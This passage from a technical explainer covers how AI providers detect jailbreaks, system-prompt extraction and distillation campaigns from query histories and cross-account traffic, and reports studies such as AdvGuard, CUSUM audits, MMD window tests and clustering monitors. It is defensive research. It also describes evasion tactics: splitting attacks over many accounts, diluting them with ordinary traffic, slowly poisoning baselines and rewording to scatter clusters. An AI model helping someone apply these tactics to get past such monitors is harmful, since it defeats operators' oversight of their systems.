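High volume, a fast rate, steady timing and templated wording are all normal on an API, so by themselves they are weak evidence of hostility. They may still help when an account departs from its own past behavior. If a customer has sent 5,000 similar requests every night for a year and suddenly sends 50,000 different ones, the change is worth investigating, although the customer may only have launched a new product.

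Similarly, many business applications call an API from a fairly stable set of servers, so a sudden scatter of addresses may mean that someone has stolen the access key. The intruder in Sysdig's case used stolen cloud credentials to make the 12 calls from 11 addresses. Client strings still help in the few cases where an attacker has left an incriminating label in place.

The best of these signals on an API is probably a long series of attempts to get something the model refuses to provide, with small changes after each refusal. It depends on what the sender is trying to do, so it can also catch slow scripts and people typing by hand. But on APIs it often has an innocent cause. A company that runs a popular chatbot passes on its users' jailbreaks, so its account collects refusals even though the company has done nothing wrong. Barking Iguana points out that on Amazon's model-hosting service,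 logs identify the application but not the person using it, unless the developer adds that information to each call. Without it, the operator may detect an attack but be unable to tell the attacker from thousands of other users of the same product.

This signal doesn't detect extraction attacks either, because the model answers each question. The operator can use only the volume and range of the questions, and a large legitimate customer can easily match both.

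## Detecting an attack from one user's series of queries

Most filters judge each message on its own. Suppose someone wants the code word from the pool's chatbot. Over an hour, they ask what the chatbot can help with, whether it follows any guidelines and how those guidelines are worded, then ask the last question in 30 slightly different ways. A filter may pass every message, because curious customers ask such things too. The evidence of an attack is that one person keeps asking about the same hidden text.

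A stricter filter would catch some of these messages but would also block the curious customers. With stateful detection, the operator instead stores a user's earlier requests and judges each new one together with them.

### Near copies of a picture

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, models that give a picture a label such as "dog". An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. If the service returns only a label, the attacker usually has to send thousands of near copies of the picture and watch for the label to change.

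Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that exploits this repetition. A neural network converts each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike, and the detector stores each user's lists. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures from the same user and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the user is probably sending near copies, and the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag only 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order.

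In tests of two standard attacks, one needed about 14,700 queries on average and set off 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off one detection per 51 queries, which is about as fast as a detector can be if it needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence makes them expensive because the attacker needs a new account after each detection. If an account costs 2 euros to set up, the cheaper attack costs 576 euros per altered picture. Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by disguising the pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their brightness, but these attacks still set off at least 100 detections on average.

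A related detector, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), was meant to stop people from stealing models. It measured the distances between each client's queries, which roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary clients. The extraction attacks known at the time used artificial queries designed to reveal as much as possible about the model, and their distances did not fit the curve. PRADA detected all of those attacks with no false positives, but Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker could defeat it by adding dummy queries to restore the curve or by spreading the queries over several clients.

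*D-ADD* (2025), a later paper on model stealing, points out that PRADA depends on the attacker's queries coming from clearly different sources. An extraction attack on a language model may consist entirely of ordinary questions, so its queries may not have this mix of sources.

### Telling an attack from a security camera

Innocent users can also send near copies. A shop that uses a classifier to watch its car park may submit thousands of almost identical pictures a day. Such queries caused problems for Blacklight, a 2022 detector that reduces each picture to a set of short codes and looks for matches in a database of all users' earlier queries.

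Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second check. Their detector first collects series of similar pictures, as Blacklight does, then tracks the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first picture. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next picture, so the confidence tends to shift steadily in one direction. With camera stills, the confidence mostly moves up and down at random. The detector flags a series if a standard statistical test indicates that each value depends on earlier ones. This requires at least 15 pictures.

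The researchers tested 100 series of each kind, with 50 pictures in each. These are the numbers of series flagged on the larger of their two image sets:

| Series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-step detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| **Unrelated pictures** | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Noisy copies of one picture** | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| **Camera stills** | 96 | 0 | 0 |

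Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but also made it miss most of the attacks. The two-step detector avoided this tradeoff by using a second kind of evidence. In a harder test, it caught nearly all of the attack queries hidden among thousands of others. Its average false positive rate was at most 6%, although the rate reached 9% against one attack. Blacklight's average was as high as 42%.

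An operator could have a judge score a chatbot's replies, since they don't come with a single confidence value to track. In the earlier example, four attempts to get "marigold" scored 0.0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, the same kind of steady shift. But by the time the trend is clear, the chatbot may already have revealed the word.

### AdvGuard

AdvGuard, published in October 2026, applies stateful detection to language models. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, designed it to stop system-prompt extraction. It reads only the user's messages, so it does not need to see the system prompt or the replies. Each new message goes through up to five steps:

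1. **Message score.** A small language model, trained on known extraction attempts, scores the message from 0 to 1. AdvGuard can block a message that scores above 0.8 immediately.
2. **Embedding.** Another small model turns the message into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Link.** AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier message in the session and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using 10,000 ordinary messages. Linked messages gradually form groups.
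4. **Group filter.** AdvGuard adds up the similarities of all the links in each group. Once a group contains 30 messages, a standard test for outliers checks whether its total is unusually high compared with those of other groups.
5. **Graph classifier.** A neural network examines any group that fails this test. It sees how strong the links are and how they connect, but not the text. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

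Suppose a swimmer asks three questions about lane bookings, joined by two links with a similarity of 0.7 each. The group's total is 1.4. If another user sends 30 versions of one request, joined by 29 links with a similarity of 0.8 each, the total is 23.2.

The last step is needed because honest work can also produce a high total. Someone polishing a cover letter sends many similar messages, but each version may build mainly on the previous one, which gives a chain of links. Someone who keeps returning to the same starting point produces a star. The filter cannot distinguish a chain from a star with equally strong links because their totals are the same. Neither shape alone is proof of an attack, so the classifier has to learn from examples which arrangements are typical of attacks. On real ChatGPT chats, adding this step reduced the false positive rate from 6.7% to 3.2%.

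Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on messages from four extraction attacks, mixed with five sets of ordinary requests at a ratio of one attack message to nine ordinary ones. Recall ranged from 91.14% to 100%, and the false positive rate was at most 3.4%. They also compared AdvGuard with stateless filters, which judge each message separately. On the attack that was hardest for these filters, one caught about 35% of the messages and another about 71%, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. AdvGuard took an average of 32.96 milliseconds per message, which a user would hardly notice.

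They also ran two attacks that adapt to the target's replies, using four open models from 2024 or earlier. The attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases with no defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. Another defence, PromptKeeper, did about as well, but it needs access to the secret prompt and has to check the replies.

### What AdvGuard needs in order to work

AdvGuard assumes that all of an attacker's messages arrive in order in one session, and that no accounts are working together. It also needs a fairly long history. In one test, the researchers varied the number of messages that a group must contain before the classifier judges it:

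| Minimum group size | Recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 72% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 30 | 98% |

Until a group has 30 messages, the only protection is the message score. In a separate test on three sets of conversations, the score alone caught 69% of attack messages. It caught at least 95% on collections of more direct requests for the system prompt.

The false positive rates need some caution because the paper does not explain the difference between them. On the ChatGPT conversations, the message score alone wrongly flagged 18.3% of ordinary messages, but the complete system flagged only 3.2%. A high message score is enough to block a message in step 1, so the later steps should not be able to undo those mistakes. The complete system may have used a stricter threshold for the score, or the 3.2% may leave out errors from step 1.

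The ordinary conversations were also short, with averages of 4 to 12 turns in the three collections. Few innocent users in the test would have sent 30 related messages, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifier would treat someone who takes a cover letter through 40 drafts. If it mistakes such a user for an attacker, AdvGuard blocks the whole session. A false positive rate per message is therefore hard to interpret, because the mistakes may be concentrated on a few people who do a lot of repetitive work.

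AdvGuard was less useful for other attacks. On a set of jailbreaks, it had the same recall as a stateless filter (93.65%) and wrongly flagged 10.11% of benign messages, compared with the filter's 12.70%, so the query history seems to have added little. AdvGuard did generalise well to extraction attacks it had not seen in training, with an average recall of 99.98%, but all of these attacks came from tools or methods that generate many related prompts.

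### Adding up small suspicions

AdvGuard looks for messages that resemble each other. A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, instead adds up how suspicious each message is. After each turn t, the monitor updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the suspicion score of the latest message, and k is an allowance for the suspicion scores that ordinary messages get. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h.

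Suppose k is 0.3, h is 0.8, and a user sends the pool's chatbot six messages:

| Turn | Score x | x − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | +0.4 | **1.0: alarm** |

A filter that blocks single messages scoring above 0.8 would have let all six through. The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm at turn 6 because three moderately suspicious messages came in a row. The second message, which came between two harmless ones, did not contribute to the alarm.

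The total can never fall below zero. Without this rule, 100 harmless messages scoring 0.1 each would lower the total to −20, and an attacker could then send dozens of suspicious messages before the alarm went off.

The test works only if scores average less than k in ordinary conversations and more than k once an attack begins. If an attacker's messages average 0.5, the total rises by about 0.2 per turn and passes 0.8 after about five turns. If they average 0.25, the total tends to fall back to zero, and any alarm is due to chance. When the condition holds and the scores have a suitable form, a theorem by the statistician Gary Lorden shows that essentially no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

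### An audit of 6,000 conversations

That condition failed badly in an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). The audit ran a cumulative-sum monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models. It replaced x − k with a number that is positive when a turn's score is more typical of harmful turns and negative when it is more typical of harmless ones.

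| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ended in a jailbreak** | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| **Did not** | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| **Total** | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor's recall was 12.11% and its false positive rate was 15.1%, so it was slightly more likely to raise an alarm when there was no jailbreak than when there was one. Its precision was 36.9%, lower than random selection would have achieved, because 42.1% of conversations ended in a jailbreak.

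Pratap and colleagues trace the failure to the scores. Each turn looked polite and harmless, and the harmful purpose appeared only in the conversation as a whole. The scores for successful attacks therefore stayed in the same range as those for harmless conversations, and the running total did not grow. No choice of k or h can fix this, because the scores lack the information needed to distinguish these attacks from harmless conversations.

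The alarm rate also had little relation to how often each model was jailbroken. Conversations with Gemma set off alarms most often (26.8%), although only 21.0% ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.7%.

The 15.1% figure may make the monitor look worse than it is. The audit treats every conversation that did not end in a jailbreak as clean, but these appear to include attacks that the model resisted. An operator looking for attackers would want an alarm on a failed attack, so some of the 523 alarms counted as false may have been correct. Even so, the monitor missed 88% of the successful attacks.

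The audit is also narrower than it appears. The monitor came from an earlier paper that reported 93% success on its own benchmark but did not specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so the auditors chose the cumulative-sum rule themselves. The audit used a keyword list to score half of the conversations and a language model to score the other half, but it does not report the two halves separately. A keyword list would probably miss polite requests. The language model may have done better, in which case the combined figure understates what this kind of monitor can do.

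The result is therefore good evidence against adding up weak scores, but not against monitoring whole conversations. An operator could have a model read the entire conversation after each turn and judge its purpose, which might reveal something that no single message shows. Before relying on any running total, the operator should plot the scores from known attacks beside those from ordinary conversations, because the total will be useless if the two look the same.

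### Flags on an account

An operator that already has a message filter can get a simple form of memory by counting its flags on each account. Suppose the filter flags 2% of innocent users' messages and 20% of attackers' messages, and one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is hostile by 10 (20% divided by 2%). Each unflagged message multiplies them by about 0.82 (80% divided by 98%). After 50 messages, the chances are:

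| Flags | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 7 | 62% |
| 8 | 95% |

Five flags in 50 messages justify only a weak suspicion that a user is an attacker. An innocent user would get one on average and an attacker ten, but attackers are rare. Eight flags justify a strong suspicion, even though the filter misses four out of five of an attacker's messages.

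The operator has to consider the number of messages as well as the number of flags. An innocent customer who sends 10,000 messages will collect about 200 flags from this filter, and a rule that closes accounts at ten flags would remove the busiest customers first.

The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day may get flagged every day for the same innocent reason. Eight such flags are much weaker evidence than eight flags on unrelated subjects, and a reviewer who reads one of the messages may be able to explain them all.

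Flags are a particular problem for attackers who need many attempts. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), an automated search against a deployed classifier took about 660,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans, and repeated flags would probably have got standard accounts banned.

### When a history helps

A user's query history is most useful for detection when the attacker has to learn from the target's replies. This kind of search takes many attempts, each similar enough to an earlier one that the attacker can learn from the difference in replies. The attacker can make the attempts less alike, but then usually learns less from each. The Crucible script that failed 613 times would have given a detector like AdvGuard plenty of queries to analyze, but the riddle player's twelve attempts would have been too few for AdvGuard's group filter.

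A user's query history does not include attempts made on other systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect an attacker who develops an altered picture on another model and sends only the finished version. Query history also cannot expose someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website. A stateless filter is better suited to this case because it can compare the message with a list of known jailbreaks without using any information about the sender.

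Detection also depends on how the operator divides up the history. The slow script that sends a variant every ten minutes would reach 30 related messages in about five hours if the account had one continuous history, but would never reach that number within a short session. AdvGuard also clears its history at intervals, for example every 24 hours, to limit storage, and Nayan and colleagues accept that this can help slow attacks evade detection.

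An attacker who opens a new account for every attempt leaves only one-message histories. Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting an attack between identities makes it less efficient, because the attacker needs more queries and must piece the results together. But a program can collect replies from 100 accounts almost as easily as from one, so the main obstacle is probably the price of the accounts. If accounts are free, a detector that looks at each one separately offers little protection, and the operator has to work out which accounts belong together.

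## Detecting an attack spread over many accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily match.

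Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

### Signs that accounts belong together

Anthropic describes four signs of coordination:

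- **Timing:** Accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, as if a program were dividing one workload among them.
- **Payment:** Some of these accounts shared payment methods.
- **Repeated structure:** Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The example it gives asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which is harmless by itself.
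- **Narrow focus:** The queries concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training a model, such as coding and using tools.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Colleagues may share a company card, and scheduled jobs at unrelated companies often start on the hour. Combining signs reduces false matches, but many can remain when there are many accounts to compare. Suppose that 1 in 100 pairs of unrelated accounts have matching timing, 1 in 1,000 use similar prompts, and the two are independent. Then 1 unrelated pair in 100,000 would match on both by chance. Since 24,000 accounts form about 288 million pairs, about 2,900 unrelated pairs would still match.

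All of this comes from Anthropic. The company says that it identified the three companies from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same actors. Its post gives no account-level data or estimate of how many innocent accounts it flagged, so outsiders can't check the claims. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* repeats the accusations and includes no reply from any of the three.

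Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extends the accusations to seven Chinese companies. A news report carried by WDEZ, a radio station, treats them as allegations. Two of the cases would pose very different problems for a detector:

| | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| **Exchanges** | Nearly 3 million a day at the peak | Almost 300,000 in ten days |
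| **Accounts** | More than 3,500 | 5,380 |
| **Exchanges per account per day** | About 850 at the peak | Fewer than 6 |
| **Content** | A fixed instruction added to every request | Requests from Moonshot's own customers |

A limit on each account's volume might catch the first campaign, and a search for the fixed instruction certainly could. The second is much harder to detect. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, so real people had written the requests for their own purposes.

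Payment and network data may not help either. Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and it links the pool to Alibaba. An operator facing such a pool may have to rely on the queries alone.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether the mix of subjects in a window of 1,500 queries differs from that of ordinary traffic. The test does not use account information, so the queries may come from one user or thousands.

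A small language model first turns each query into an embedding. The detector then compares the window with a batch of 1,500 benign queries from the operator's records, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, its square is:

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the benign batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

In symbols, with x and x′ for different queries in the window, y and y′ for different queries in the benign batch, and k for the similarity of two queries:

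MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The similarity k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. If both sets come from the same traffic, the three averages will be about equal, say 0.40, and the result will be about zero. If the window's queries are more similar to each other than usual (0.50) and slightly less similar to the benign ones (0.38), the result is 0.50 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.14.

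The detector repeats the comparison with 20 benign batches and averages the results. To set the threshold, it makes 1,000 comparisons between pairs of benign batches and uses the 95th percentile of the results. The operator therefore needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones and got these average results:

| Attackers' share of the window | Windows flagged |
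|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5% false positives. The actual rate was 0.3%, probably because the detector averages 20 comparisons for each incoming window, but its threshold was set using single comparisons. With one benign batch instead of 20, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

The MMD test did much better than PRADA, the 2018 detector based on distances between a client's queries. In its original form, PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of benign ones. A method that scores each query separately and averages the scores detected 70.5% of windows with a 5% attack share, more than MMD did, but it also flagged 14.2% of benign windows.

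### Dilution

An attacker gains nothing against this test by opening more accounts, since the test never looks at accounts. Mixing the attack with more ordinary traffic does help. If attackers supply a share ρ of the window, and the rest resembles the operator's benign records, the expected score is approximately:

ρ² × the score of a pure attack window

In the example above, a pure attack scores 0.14. An attack that makes up 25% of the window scores about 0.009, and one that makes up 5% scores 0.00035, 400 times lower than the pure attack's score.

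Scores also vary by chance, even between two benign batches. This variation is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so a window four times as large can reveal an attack share about half as big. On five of the pairings, the detection rate for a 5% attack share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

On a busy service, an attacker's share of queries may be far below 5%. An attacker who sends 20,000 of 2 million daily queries accounts for 1%. The operator could use much larger windows, or raise the share by testing part of the traffic separately, such as all accounts opened in the past month.

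The operator's benign records also need to be free of attacks. Liu and colleagues added extraction queries to these records, recalculated the threshold and measured how many windows the detector flagged:

| Attack share of the records | Clean windows | Windows with 5% attacks | Windows with 10% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| **1%** | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| **5%** | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
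| **10%** | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The detector responds to the difference between the share of attacks in the records and the share in the window. When both are 5%, it finds almost nothing. When the records contain 5% attacks, it flags clean windows about as often as it would flag a 5% attack with clean records. An operator who misses a slow campaign and adds its queries to the records could therefore raise alarms about honest customers.

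Attackers can also choose less conspicuous queries. In one experiment, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

The 0.3% false positive rate was measured on data that varied less than real traffic. Liu and colleagues used real chat messages as the benign traffic for only one of their four attack methods. For the other three, they used standard test sets, such as film reviews or reading-comprehension questions. They also took the benign windows from the same collections as the benign records, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applied an MMD test to weeks of real chat traffic and got 11.6% false alarms with a threshold meant to produce 1%.

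### Clustering requests from different accounts

The traffic-window test can detect that a window contains something unusual, but not which accounts are responsible. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that evaluates each request as it arrives, together with similar requests from other accounts. They tested it on hacking exercises that a program had divided among many accounts so that each part looked like ordinary engineering work.

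The monitor works in five steps:

1. **Local score.** A language model scores the request's suspiciousness from 0 to 1, based only on the conversation it belongs to.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the conversation so far into an embedding.
3. **Nearest cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar requests. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
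4. **Accumulated suspicion.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. **Escalation.** If the total passes a limit, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier requests in the cluster. This model decides whether to allow the new request.

Suppose the limit on the sum of a cluster's three highest scores is 1.2, and three accounts send related requests that score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. No single score would justify a refusal, but they add up to 1.35, so the monitor escalates the third request.

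Clustering reduces the number of comparisons the monitor makes for each new request. If a service has a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, the monitor makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Because escalation is rare, about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

The cumulative-sum monitor that Pratap and colleagues audited also added up weak scores, and it did worse than chance. Brown and colleagues use the total only to decide when to look more closely. A model that can read the requests side by side then makes the final decision, and it is told to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

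They compared the monitor with one that judges each conversation separately:

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| **10** | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| **100** | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| **100** | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may have made some progress before the first refusal. The clustering monitor tended to act sooner than the other one.

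Brown and colleagues say the advantage persists but narrows as the benign background grows. The table doesn't show how quickly it narrows, because the false positive rates differ between the two backgrounds, but the larger background clearly made detection harder. To catch 85% of campaigns at 100 to 1, the clustering monitor had to refuse something in 4.30% of benign conversations. At 10 to 1, it caught as many as 87.2% while refusing something in at most 3.09% of benign conversations. This is probably because innocent requests fill up the clusters and make the attacker's requests harder for the second model to pick out.

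In the paper's example, 272 harmful conversations are hidden among 27,200 benign ones. Even this 100-to-1 ratio is low, because a large provider would have far more benign conversations. The benign conversations in the example also came from public records of coding agents and web tasks, not from a provider's own customers.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter a campaign over neighbouring clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters at once. The testers also found that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's list too long and caused false alarms.

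Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts and the monitor could compare them. It therefore works better than AdvGuard against an attacker who opens a new account for every attempt. But it would probably miss most extraction attacks. Ordinary questions get low suspicion scores, so a cluster could contain thousands of them without reaching the limit.

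### Ordinary users who act alike

Khilar asks what an operator can learn about extraction from queries alone when payment and network data don't link the accounts. The answer depends mostly on innocent users, because they also act in groups. On the night before a homework deadline, hundreds of students may ask about the same problems, and a monitor that searches for similar accounts will find theirs.

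To be detected, a campaign must stand out more than the most distinctive innocent group in the same week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. Suppose a monitor scores each group of accounts, and the highest-scoring innocent group stays below 3.2 in 99 weeks out of 100. An operator who can accept false alarms in only 1% of weeks has to set the threshold at 3.2. A campaign that scores 3.0 will go undetected, even if the average group scores 0.5.

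If an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, no monitor can reliably tell them apart. Let α be the acceptable rate of false alarms and π the share of weeks in which such a group appears. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability r will also flag the innocent group with probability r, which causes false alarms in a share πr of all weeks. This share can't exceed α, so:

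r ≤ α/π

If α is 1% and the innocent group appears in one week out of five, no monitor can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time.

A campaign that differs only slightly from every innocent group can be detected in principle, but detection takes longer. The best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the probability of a false alarm and D measures how much the campaign changes the distribution of weekly scores. With α at 1%, detection takes about five weeks if D is 1 and about 46 weeks if D is 0.1, by which time the attacker may have all the answers they need.

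### Fifty accounts among real chat users

Khilar tested several detectors on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each network address as an account. Khilar added campaigns of 50 invented accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent only as many queries as a typical user, and detectors that judged accounts separately caught almost nothing.

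The better detectors look for accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. They represent each account as a vector that shows how its topics differ from those in the previous four weeks of traffic. If 50 accounts all ask about maths, their vectors point in roughly the same direction.

The first version gave more weight to longer arrows. An innocent user who asked only about chemistry could therefore dominate the result, while an attacker could shorten the campaign's arrows by padding each account with ordinary questions. A later version, called hollowed selection, compares only directions. After subtracting the week's average arrow, it calculates the similarity of accounts a and b, with arrows y_a and y_b, as:

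R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖)

The similarity between two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which does not depend on the arrows' length. The detector sets each account's similarity to itself to zero so that a single unusual account cannot dominate the result. It then finds the group whose arrows point in the most similar directions and compares the group's score with those from past weeks.

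Khilar fixed the detectors in advance and ran them on 17 later weeks:

| Campaign | First version | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Maths questions from a training dataset** | 86% | 100% |
| **Half maths questions, half ordinary prompts** | 0% | 57% |
| **Real users' prompts, with extra maths** | 0% | 4% |
| **No campaign (false alarms)** | 1.8% | 1.9% |

When the test included all reasonably active accounts in each week, instead of smaller samples, hollowed selection caught 96% of the half-and-half campaigns.

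The false alarm rate was about twice the intended 1%, although 17 weeks is too short to measure it precisely. Fixing the detectors beforehand was a good precaution. Khilar also published all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed.

An alarm identifies only some of the accounts in a campaign. In earlier tests, the first version flagged only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, though nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker. The detectors also respond to a subject shared across accounts, whatever the reason, so a customer running a maths benchmark from ten accounts triggered them about as often as an extraction attack did.

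### "A filter, not a wall"

Khilar describes query monitoring as "a filter, not a wall" because it catches straightforward campaigns but can be evaded in several ways. The easiest is to hide among more users. The 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but they would make up only 0.05% on a service with 100,000 accounts. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of accounts, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near 1%.

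Another experiment showed why. It kept the 50 accounts and added more innocent ones, using an ideal threshold that a real operator would have no way to set:

| Total accounts | Campaigns caught by the first version |
|---|---|
| 250 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0% |

The detector was failing to find the right group of 50 accounts among so many others. If it had scored that group, the accounts would still have exceeded the threshold in every case. A variant that scored up to 20 groups found nearly all of these campaigns, but only with the ideal threshold.

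Payment or network data can make this search much easier. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the attacker's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the total by looking for others with similar directions. This test also assumed an ideal threshold, as well as knowledge of the campaign's size. Still, it suggests that an operator who has linked a few accounts through a shared card should use those accounts' queries to look for the rest.

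Attackers can also evade detection by starting slowly. A detector learns what normal traffic looks like from past weeks, so a campaign that grows gradually during those weeks becomes part of its baseline. When a campaign built up over eight weeks, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and detection by the first version fell from 80% to 2%. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they added attacks to their benign records. Comparing traffic with an old copy of the records helps somewhat, but ordinary traffic drifts away from that copy and causes more false alarms.

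Staying hidden can reduce what the attacker learns. Khilar took a small model that could solve only 3.5% of a set of school maths problems and trained it on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 queries, the easily detected campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4.

That difference is encouraging for operators, but it comes from one small model and 400 test problems. It also disappeared when the model being trained already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. One such model gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and padding the campaign with ordinary questions made no difference.

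A company that relays its own customers' requests may be able to avoid detection without giving up useful queries, because real people constantly supply them. Its accounts could look just like those of other users. If they match exactly, the α/π limit applies and no monitor that reads only queries can tell them apart. However, Khilar did not test a relay, and a real one might be detectable, for example if it mixes several people's conversations in one account.

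Khilar proposes that operators test whether accounts are linked by slowing down a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. The random timing prevents an attacker from distorting the test by changing past traffic. Anthropic reports that when it banned one pool of accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to another pool. But in simulations, an honest team with backup accounts set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Slowing down a group also harms any innocent customers in it.

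### How the three methods compare

The three methods suit different attacks and need different data:

| | Liu and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Khilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit judged** | A window of queries | A request, with related ones from other accounts | A group of accounts over a week |
| **Data needed** | Embeddings and clean records of benign queries | Conversations, suspicion scores and a store of earlier requests | Each account's queries and many past weeks |
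| **Benign traffic in the tests** | Mostly standard test sets | Public records of coding agents and web tasks | Real chats, with network addresses as accounts |
| **Attack traffic in the tests** | Queries from four published extraction methods | The researchers' own attacks | Prompts divided among invented accounts |

Their false positive rates are not comparable because the 0.3% is a share of windows, the 1.47% is a share of conversations, and the 1.9% is a share of weekly tests, each of which covers dozens or hundreds of accounts.

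All three studies placed simulated attacks in the traffic, so the results depend on how realistic those attacks were. Khilar used the most realistic benign traffic, and the MMD test's false alarms on it are a good reason to distrust false-alarm rates measured on standard test sets. But even this traffic came from people chatting rather than from customers using an API.

Providers have the traffic needed to settle this, and could start by measuring how similarly their innocent customers behave. Khilar has released a program that does this by comparing the strongest coordination among real accounts with the level after shuffling queries between accounts. On WildChat, the ratio was 1.14 in one period and 2.22 in a later one, so a provider would need to repeat the measurement regularly.

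## Detection in real time: false alarms, delay and response

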